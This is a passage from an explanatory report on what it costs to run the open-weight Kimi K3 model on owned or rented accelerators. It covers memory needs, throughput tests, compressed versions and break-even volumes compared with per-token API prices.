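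| Total | about 2,780 billion | | 1,561 GB |

The same numbers come close to K3's figure of 104 billion active parameters. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, which comes to about 49 billion expert parameters across the model. Adding the 57 billion parameters outside the experts gives 106 billion, but a few of those, such as the ones used to read images, aren't needed for every token.

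### Why inactive parameters still need memory

The software keeps all of K3's experts ready because each token may need different ones, and K3 selects them separately in nearly all of its 93 layers.

A company could leave the experts on a disk and load them when needed, but this would be extremely slow. The experts that one token uses take up about 26 GB, and a fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 10 GB per second, so each token would take about 2.6 seconds. The 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer in the contract example would take nearly three hours.

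When K3 serves many users at once, hardly any experts are inactive, so few can be left out. If K3 routed tokens to experts evenly and at random, 64 simultaneous requests would use about two-thirds of the experts in a layer at every step, and 256 requests would use 99% of them. Actual routing is less even. In one layer, qtum found that the busiest expert processed 57,948 tokens of sample text and the least busy only 52, so removing the least-used experts is one way to shrink the model.

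### Why the chips need fast links

No single accelerator has 1.56 TB of memory, so the software has to split the model across several. Usually each accelerator stores a slice of every layer. The accelerators process their slices at the same time, then combine the results before the next layer can start.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running language models, describes a simple version of this with two exchanges per layer. Over 93 layers, that makes 186 exchanges for every token. At 100 tokens per second, the chips would have to exchange results more than 18,000 times a second, and any delay in the links would leave them waiting.

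Nvidia's NVLink carries data between chips in a server, or across a whole rack in its larger systems, much faster than an ordinary network. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 accelerators in four servers joined by ordinary Ethernet and got 5.8 tokens per second for one user. vLLM got 111 tokens per second from eight GB300 accelerators linked by NVLink. The slower connection between servers explains only part of the difference, because the H100s also have to convert K3's 4-bit numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them.

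### Memory for conversations

The machine also has to store information about the text it is processing. Most language models keep a record of every token in every layer, which takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. K3 does this in only 24 of its layers. The other 69 keep a running summary whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets.

In Hyperstack's log, 3.62 GB of memory on each card held the records of 140,352 tokens, or about 28 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a conversation of a million tokens, roughly K3's limit, would need about 28 GB. If the model is split across cards in the usual way, every card needs its own copy of those records, so eight cards would use about 224 GB for one such conversation.

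The log shows that Hyperstack's server had reserved memory for only about 140,000 tokens, shared among all users, although Hyperstack advertised K3's full million-token limit and the server accepted that setting. The average request in Dubach's coding session had 119,000 input tokens, so the server as configured could have held only one like it at a time. Each card had about 10 GB of memory to spare, enough to raise the total to around half a million tokens.

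### Which machines are large enough

| Hardware | Total memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | 25 GB too little |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| 32 H100s | about 2,720 GB | about 1,160 GB |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 accelerators) | about 13,400 GB | about 11,800 GB |

vLLM gives one server with eight B300s as the minimum and says that K3 can "barely fit". The 743 GB left over may seem generous, but it amounts to 93 GB per chip. That is room for three million-token conversations at most, and fewer in practice because the chips also need working space. Storing the records at 8 bits instead of 16 would double the number. vLLM also lists eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators as an alternative.

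Eight B200s are just short of what the model needs, so a company using that chip needs a second server. vLLM's recipe page lists a setup with two H200 servers, while NVIDIA's deployment guide uses 32 H200s for one copy of the model. A recommended setup may include more chips than the model needs so that it can handle more users or longer conversations.

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, Moonshot recommended 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them to run K3 efficiently, though this is not a minimum. With the experts spread over 64 of them, each accelerator holds only 14 of the 896 experts in a layer and can process many users' tokens through the same expert together. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) dismissed the recommendation as "a footnote" rather than a plan for sizing a cluster, which is fair for a company with a few dozen users.

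A GB200 NVL72 rack, which connects 72 accelerators by NVLink, meets Moonshot's recommendation. NVIDIA's guide uses 16 GB200s for one copy of K3, so a rack could run four copies with eight accelerators to spare, or one large, efficient service across all 72.

### Running K3 and serving many people

A machine that answers one person quickly may be too slow when a whole department uses it. The tests below used K3 at its original precision. The last column shows how long one user would wait for the 4,000 output tokens in the contract example, not counting the time K3 takes to process the contract.

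| Hardware | Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Total output per second | Time for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300s (vLLM) | 1 | 111 | 111 | 36 seconds |
| 16 GB300s (vLLM) | 1 | 118 | 118 | 34 seconds |
| 16 B200s (Lambda) | 32 | 9.3 | 298 | 7 minutes |
| 32 H100s (Hyperstack) | 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11 minutes |
| 32 H100s (Hyperstack) | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 19 minutes |

Doubling the number of GB300s made K3 only 6% faster for a single user, because adding chips doesn't remove the delays between layers. Extra chips mainly let the system serve more users.

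Speculative decoding is a better way to speed up a single conversation. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them all at once. With this method, vLLM reached 331 tokens per second on eight GB300s. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per step in coding and similar work, but 2.6 in creative writing.

Lambda, another company that rents out accelerators, tested heavier use. It had 16 B200s handle 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. The first token took 9.4 seconds on average to arrive, and about 80 seconds or more for the slowest 1% of requests. Lambda had turned off K3's ability to read images and limited requests to about 49,000 tokens. This setup would be adequate for questions about documents of moderate length, but Dubach's coding session would have exceeded the token limit.

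Larger installations process far more tokens per chip. Lambda's machines processed about 93 tokens per second per accelerator, counting both input and output, compared with 3,976 in SemiAnalysis' test of the same type of chip. Much of the gap arises because Lambda used random text, which left nothing in the cache to reuse. But a commercial host also has more chips, more customers to keep them busy and engineers who tune the software. A company with one or two servers is therefore unlikely to match a host's cost per token.

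### Buying the hardware

The best available price for the minimum server is an estimate from ASCII.jp. It put a B300 at nearly ¥10 million, or about $62,500. Eight chips would come to just under ¥80 million, so the rest of ASCII.jp's total presumably covers the other parts of the server. ASCII.jp noted that Nvidia doesn't publish the price.

ASCII.jp expected preparing a site for the server, including its power supply, to cost tens of millions of yen more, which would bring the total to at least ¥120 million, or $750,000. A company with its own data centre might avoid some of that expense. Dell lists one of its B300 servers, the XE9780, as compatible with K3, but without a price.

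Older chips such as the H100 may not save money, because K3 needs so many of them. In *System requirements?*, a discussion on K3's download page, a user guessed that 35 H100s would cost $875,000 to $1.4 million, or $25,000 to $40,000 each. At those prices, the 32 that Hyperstack used would cost ¥128 million to ¥205 million, not including servers and networking. A forum guess is weak evidence, but 32 H100s would be cheaper than ASCII.jp's complete B300 server only if they cost well under $20,000 each.

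### Renting the hardware

Rental prices are better documented. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s as "spot" capacity, which it can take back when other customers need it, and $80 an hour without that risk. For 16 B200s, the table uses the retail price of $2.60 per accelerator-hour that SemiAnalysis assumed in its study of hosting costs. The last row is an estimate from *Kimi K3オープンウェイトモデル公開でアメリカやインドのAI活用企業は有料AIモデルを使う日常業務をどう変えるか？*, a post by the Japanese consultant 今泉 (2026) on the ITmedia blog site.

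| Rented hardware | Per hour | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 B200s at $2.60 each | ¥6,700 | ¥4.8 million | ¥58 million |
| 32 H100s, spot | ¥10,200 | ¥7.4 million | ¥90 million |
| 32 H100s, guaranteed | ¥12,800 | ¥9.2 million | ¥112 million |
| GB200 NVL72-class rack in Japan | ¥114,000 | ¥82 million | ¥1 billion |

今泉 estimated that a rack of 72 accelerators would cost ¥1 billion a year in a SoftBank or KDDI data centre with liquid cooling already installed, but didn't show the calculation. That works out to about $9.90 per accelerator-hour, almost four times SemiAnalysis' figure of $2.60 for a B200. At $2.60, the rack would cost about ¥260 million a year. Japanese data centres may charge more, and the rack's accelerators aren't quite the same product as the B200, but ¥1 billion still looks high.

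Lambda's test with 16 B200s shows that K3 doesn't need a whole rack of this class, contrary to what 今泉 wrote. A rack makes sense for a company that wants to serve thousands of employees or sell access to others. Selling access may require an agreement with Moonshot under K3's licence.

Trying K3 for a day is cheap by comparison. Hyperstack took about 52 minutes to set up a working service on empty machines, which cost $55, or about ¥8,900. Most of that went on the download, since each of the four servers needed its own copy of the model. An eight-hour day at the spot price costs about ¥82,000. Deleting the machines also deletes the model, so the next session starts with another download.

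### Does Nikkei's figure hold?

According to 聯合新聞網, Nikkei was describing investment in infrastructure, which most readers would take to mean buying equipment. The bottom of its range, "several million yen", is perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. At ASCII.jp's price, that wouldn't buy a single B300, and K3 needs eight. The top of the range, several tens of millions of yen, still wouldn't buy a complete server, even excluding site preparation.

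Nikkei didn't name a machine, so the figure could be for a rental, a machine that keeps most of K3 in ordinary memory, or a smaller server running a more heavily compressed copy, rather than for buying a server for the original model.

At Hyperstack's spot price, a rental costs ¥1 million after about four days and ¥100 million after about 13 months, so it fits the range easily. The customer gets the original model at full precision but has to keep paying to use it, and can lose spot machines partway through a job. The customer also owns nothing at the end, so it is odd to call this an infrastructure investment.

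### Using ordinary memory

Accelerators use fast, expensive memory. A server's ordinary memory is cheaper and can be much larger, so a company can keep the experts there and use fewer accelerators for the rest of the model.

qtum did this on a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory. The server could load K3 at its original precision, which qtum used as the reference for judging compressed copies. At the forum's prices, the eight H100s would cost ¥32 million to ¥51 million. The server and its memory would add to that, but the total could still be within "tens of millions".

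K3 runs much more slowly on a machine like this. A heavily compressed copy generated 6.8 tokens per second and read its input at only 3 tokens per second. At those speeds, the contract question would take almost two hours, nearly all of it spent reading the contract. The original-precision version read no faster. While preparing the compressed copy, qtum needed 708 seconds to run 2,048 tokens through the original, although collecting statistics may have slowed the process. The machine could work through a few documents overnight, but it would be too slow for an agent that reads millions of tokens.

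### Compressing the model further

A buyer can also choose a copy of K3 with fewer than 4 bits per parameter. In *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, measured how often its versions and the original gave the same next token the highest probability.

| Version | Size | Memory needed | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 GB | 1,600 GB | 100% |
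| 2-bit, largest | 861 GB | 880 GB | 90% |
| 2-bit, smallest | 711 GB | 726 GB | 84% |
| 1-bit, smallest | 594 GB | 610 GB | 79% |

The labels refer to the experts, and some other parts of each version use more bits. At a 79% match, the 1-bit version would prefer a different token more than 800 times over 4,000 tokens. A different token isn't necessarily wrong, because there are often several good ways to continue a sentence, but any of them could be an error that affects the rest of the work. Unsloth called the result "surprisingly usable" but didn't compare the compressed versions on finished tasks, so a buyer can't tell how much of K3's advantage over smaller models would remain.

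According to Unsloth, K3 can run on an Nvidia DGX Station, or on an Apple Mac Studio connected to another device with 128 GB of memory. Machines like these are the most likely basis for the low end of Nikkei's range, but Unsloth gives no prices or speeds for them. Its estimate of about 20 tokens per second is for B200s, which cost far more.

qtum made K3 small enough for a machine with 512 GB of memory by also removing the 64 least important experts in each layer. The resulting file is 503 GiB, or about 540 GB. Its score for predicting a sample text was slightly worse than with all the experts, but the difference was within the margin of error. There is a limit to this kind of saving. When qtum tried a cruder 1-bit format that reduced the file to 467 GiB, the model became unusable.

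QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a more practical compromise for a company with many users. It averages about 2.5 bits per expert parameter and fits on one server with eight H200s, half as many as the original needs. QuantTrio measured 57 tokens per second for one user and 800 to 900 in total for 64 users, or about 13 each. These tests used short prompts, so the speeds aren't directly comparable with Lambda's, but they are fast enough for everyday work. The server also had room for conversations of about 700,000 tokens.

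A company using the compressed model can't be sure of its quality, because QuantTrio reports no tests of its performance and advises users to run their own. QuantTrio also gives no price for the hardware. An eight-H200 server probably costs less than ASCII.jp's B300 server, which would put it near the top of Nikkei's range. If Nikkei meant a machine that a company could buy and share among its staff, this server is the most plausible candidate, but it would run a compressed version of the K3 that came sixth in Nikkei's ranking.

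## When self-hosting is cheaper than paying per token

A company running K3 on its own eight-accelerator server would have to process about 38 billion tokens a month to match Moonshot's price for coding work like Dubach's session. If half its tokens were new input and half were output, it would need about 2.2 billion. The server can process either amount, but the coding work would have to continue outside office hours to reach 38 billion.

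### The break-even formula

The break-even volume is the number of tokens a month at which self-hosting costs the same as the API:

break-even volume = monthly fixed cost ÷ (API price per token − running cost per token)

The fixed cost covers hardware, written off over its life, plus space, staff and spare parts. The API price is the average price per million tokens for the buyer's own mix. At K3's list prices, this average is $0.52 for Dubach's mostly cached session and $9.00 for equal amounts of new input and output.

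The running cost per token is mainly electricity. On the server below, it would be less than one cent per million tokens of coding work, even if the machine used no power when idle. The calculations here therefore treat electricity as a fixed cost and leave out the running cost.

### An owned server and a rented rack

| Monthly cost | Owned server, 8 B300s | Rented rack, 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
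| Hardware | $9,170 | $262,800 |
| Data-centre space | $2,980 | included in rent |
| Electricity | $1,110 | included in rent |
| Spares and repairs | $2,290 | included in rent |
| Staff | $4,170 | $16,670 |
| Total | about $19,700 | about $279,500 |

The server costs about $550,000, spread over five years. That is the US list price in The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). ASCII.jp's estimate for Japan was more than $625,000. The server draws 15.2 kilowatts, based on the power figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Space costs $196 per kilowatt a month, a North American rate quoted in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

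The other server costs are assumptions: 5% of the purchase price a year for spares and repairs, and a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. The total looks reasonable. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a paper on the cost of reasoning models, put the five-year cost of a similar server at $1.013 million, or $16,900 a month, including power, cooling and maintenance. The comparable figure in the table, before staff, is about $15,500 a month.

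The table's rack cost includes one full-time engineer and rent at $5.00 per accelerator-hour, the retail rate in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Some customers would pay much more. Data Gravity mentions a listing of about $10.50 an hour for the older GB200 generation, so 今泉's estimate of about $9.90 may reflect on-demand prices. Buying and installing a rack costs about $5.7 million. Spread over five years, with space added, that is roughly $121,000 a month, less than half the rent in the table.

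Dividing each total by the two API prices gives these break-even volumes:

| Tokens a month | Owned server | Rented rack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding session, $0.52 per million | 38 billion | 540 billion |
| Equal input and output, $9.00 per million | 2.2 billion | 31 billion |

The largest break-even figure is almost 250 times the smallest. The mix of tokens alone makes a 17-fold difference, so a break-even figure is of little use without the mix it assumes.

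In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, a guide from the hosting company DigitalOcean, Dugan (2026) calculated that renting eight AMD accelerators for $27,800 a month would pay off at about 1.8 billion tokens a month, or about 40 heavy users with 50 million tokens each. But Dugan priced every token as output, at $15 per million. With Dubach's mix of tokens, the same machine would need about 53 billion tokens a month to pay off, or more than 1,000 such users. Fifty million tokens a month is also not much for a programmer, since Dubach used 13.7 million in one session.

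### Whether the hardware can process that much

If the break-even volume is more than a machine can process, self-hosting can't save money at that API price. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip on coding-agent work, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. At that rate, an eight-chip server running continuously would process 128 billion tokens a month, so it breaks even on coding at 30% utilisation. At the 8,047 tokens per second per chip reported in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026), the rack would process about 1,520 billion tokens a month and break even at 35% utilisation.

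Those capacities are probably a little high for Dubach's work. The median request in the test has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, while Dubach's average request had less input and more output. The rack's capacity may be lower still. Some large systems use separate chips for reading input and generating output, and SemiAnalysis notes in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that it calculates the cost of such systems per chip of one kind, not per chip overall. If it calculated K3's throughput the same way, the rack's capacity is overstated.

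An independent test supports the figure for the server. In *It's Time to Deploy*, Kummer described running K3 on eight rented B300s for the firm Bollwerk Labs and adding requests until total speed stopped rising. The server could generate 5,240 output tokens per second or read 21,500 new input tokens per second. Kummer's cost for cached input implies about 45,000 cached tokens per second. At those speeds, Dubach's session would occupy the whole server for about five and a half minutes. The server could process 108 billion tokens a month from sessions like this one and would break even at 35% utilization.

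For equal input and output, Kummer's speeds imply a capacity of 22 billion tokens a month, so the server would break even at 10% of capacity. This is optimistic because Kummer measured reading and generating separately. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a report by the small hosting company Umans, measured both together on the same kind of server, using requests with 8,192 input and 1,000 output tokens. That server generated at most 907 output tokens per second, about half what Kummer's figures predict. Halving the capacity raises the break-even point to 20%, which is still low.

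Self-hosting K3 for coding may never break even on older chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* shows an H200 processing only 70 tokens per second. Even at the low hourly cost of a very large cloud company, that works out to $4.85 per million tokens, nine times Moonshot's price for the same kind of work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, explained that this generation of chips needs specially tuned software for K3 and that developers had not made it a priority, so better software could improve the result.

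### How busy the machine is

| Server's utilisation | Coding session, per million tokens | Equal input and output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.15 | $0.89 |
| 50% | $0.31 | $1.78 |
| 24% | $0.64 | $3.71 |
| 10% | $1.54 | $8.89 |
| 5% | $3.08 | $17.79 |
| Moonshot's price | $0.52 | $9.00 |

A company that uses its server for eight hours on 22 days a month uses it for 176 of about 730 hours, or 24% of the time. Even if the server were fully busy during those hours, coding work would cost more on it than through Moonshot. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) seems to have assumed the same working hours. It gave a capacity of 507 million tokens a month for 16 older A100 accelerators running Kimi K2. At the paper's speed of 800 tokens per second, generating that many tokens takes 176 hours.

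Real demand is less regular than this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 cost calculators and found that all of them either relied on the user's guess at utilisation or assumed 100%. Utilisation depends mostly on how many requests arrive and how quickly users need answers, so a company can't choose it. It is more realistic to start with the number of users. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, the B300 system served about ten coding agents at once at 52 tokens per second each. If that system had eight chips, the server breaks even with about three agents working day and night, or ten working 216 hours a month each.

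Kummer had too little work to fill the server. The firm used K3 to find warning signs in American company filings. Each run cost $6.00 on the rented server, compared with $2.24 through Moonshot's API. Kummer estimated that the same run would have cost $1.40 on a full server.

Companies with work that can wait can avoid paying for idle time. Kummer suggested collecting jobs, starting a rented server, running it at full load for an hour and shutting it down. Starting the server cost about $20 and running it for an hour cost $56.79, for a total of about $77. At top speed, it would generate 18.9 million output tokens in that hour, which would cost $283 from Moonshot. Work that uses mostly cached input saves hardly anything, because Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached tokens, less than the $0.35 they cost Kummer.

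Backup equipment raises the break-even point. Umans recommends groups of four B300 servers for a commercial service, with as many groups as its reliability target requires. Even one extra server, left idle as a backup, would raise the break-even point for coding from 30% to 53% of one server's capacity.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares one developer's $8,785 bill for Anthropic's API with the cost of running a model on four B200s at $16 an hour in total. It gives the self-hosting cost as either $10,752 or $2,560, which correspond to 672 and 160 hours, so the hours counted determine whether self-hosting costs more or less than the API bill. For 100 developers, it estimates $879,000 a month for the API and $256,000 for shared machines. However, the developer's Claude agents had processed 16.9 times as many tokens as the self-hosted model, so the API was cheaper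 per token. K3 also wouldn't have fit on the four B200s.

### Cheaper hosts and falling prices

If a company could buy K3 elsewhere for less than Moonshot charges, self-hosting saves money only if it costs less than that lower price. The table shows the utilisation at which each machine would break even against other prices.

| Alternative to self-hosting | Coding, server | Coding, rack | Equal mix, server | Equal mix, rack |
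|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 from Moonshot | 30% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
| K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | 44% | 53% | 15% | 23% |
| K3 from Decart, October | 49% | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| Low-priced K3 service on OpenRouter, November | 79% | 95% | 18% | 28% |

The rack's equal-mix figures assume that each of its chips is as fast as one of Kummer's. Compared with the November service, self-hosting makes little financial sense for coding, because hardly any company could keep its machines busy enough to match that price. Self-hosting can still save money on output-heavy work, because hosts have discounted output much less.

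An owner also takes the risk that API prices will fall before the server is paid off. If they fell by 30% a year (an invented rate), the average price over five years would be 55% of the starting price, and the break-even point for coding would rise from 30% to 53%. In the fifth year, the API would cost about 12 cents per million tokens, and the server couldn't cover its full cost at any volume. The company might still be right to keep using it, because the purchase price would already be spent and the server would only have to save more than its running cost of roughly $10,500 a month.

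Actual prices fell faster than that in 2026, when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro three months after K3 for a third less. But owners can benefit from new models too. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists K3.1 Pro on the same B300 and GB300 chips, so a company with either could switch without buying new hardware.

Better software may also increase a machine's capacity, but not reliably. By November, SemiAnalysis was measuring 11,814 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 rack, at twice the speed per user of its August test. The B300's cost per million tokens, however, had hardly changed, at $0.11 compared with $0.10.

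Hardware has become more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand rent for a group of recent chips that includes the B300 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reported that many server prices would rise in early 2027. A 15% increase would add about $1,400 a month to the cost of the example server. Renting by the month costs more but lets a company stop renting when API prices fall.

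### Self-hosted K3 compared with Sol and Opus 5

At early-August prices and equal token counts, self-hosted K3 would seem to become cheaper than Sol and Opus 5 for Dubach's session at about 17% or 18% utilisation. The table uses Artificial Analysis' costs per task to correct for the models' different token use. This correction assumes that the ratios between models in those tests also apply to coding sessions like Dubach's.

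| Alternative | Cost per task relative to K3 from Moonshot | Server breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, max effort, July | 1.11 | 27% |
| Opus 5, max effort, July | 2.16 | 14% |
| Sol, xhigh effort, September | 0.59 | 50% |
| Opus 5, medium effort, September | 1.10 | 27% |

The September rows are the fairer comparison because they use settings at which the rival scored about as well as K3 or slightly better.

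At 20% utilisation, self-hosted K3 would be cheaper than Opus 5 at max effort, but K3 from Moonshot would be cheaper than both. Most of the saving comes from changing the model, which a company can do without owning any hardware, so the low figure for Opus 5 is a misleading argument for buying a server.

### Reasons other than price

The Belgian research institute imec tested self-hosted, rented and commercial models on 64 coding tasks. When it considered whether to buy accelerators, it concluded "Probably not to save money". A small model running on one accelerator solved about a third of the tasks, while the best commercial model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model also solved 40, but it needed eight B200 accelerators and could serve only a couple of dozen sessions at once. imec thought that having data that must stay on site was a better reason to buy.

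Dugan points out that a host with good privacy terms may be enough, and some hosts already sell K3 on US-only servers or dedicated machines. But the documents still leave the company's premises, which some contracts or security rules forbid. Kummer likewise says that renting a server reduces the number of companies that handle the data, but full custody requires owning the hardware. Dubach notes that owning the hardware isn't enough to make the data safe, because the company then has to secure the system.

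Customisation is a weaker reason to buy a server. A company can train K3 further on its own material, but Dugan explains that this requires storing the parameters at higher precision, which takes two to four times as much memory and would not fit on the eight-B300 server. The company could rent a larger system for the training and then have a host run the result. CoreWeave customers already upload the weights they want to use.

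Self-hosting also gives a company control over K3's settings, and a wrong setting can worsen its results. When Kummer asked for structured answers without turning on a recommended option, K3 silently stopped reasoning. It found 42% of the warning signs in the filings, compared with 61% with the option on.

A developer can withdraw a closed model, change it or limit access to it, and Moonshot itself turned away new subscribers in July. Nobody can take back weights a company has downloaded, but a company doesn't need its own accelerators for this protection. It can store K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights on ordinary disks, buy access from a host, and move to another host or a rented server if the first host stops offering the model.

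A company with 5 billion tokens of coding work a month would pay Moonshot about $2,600, compared with $19,700 to run its own server. If it needs to keep its data in the building, it would therefore pay about $17,100 a month extra.
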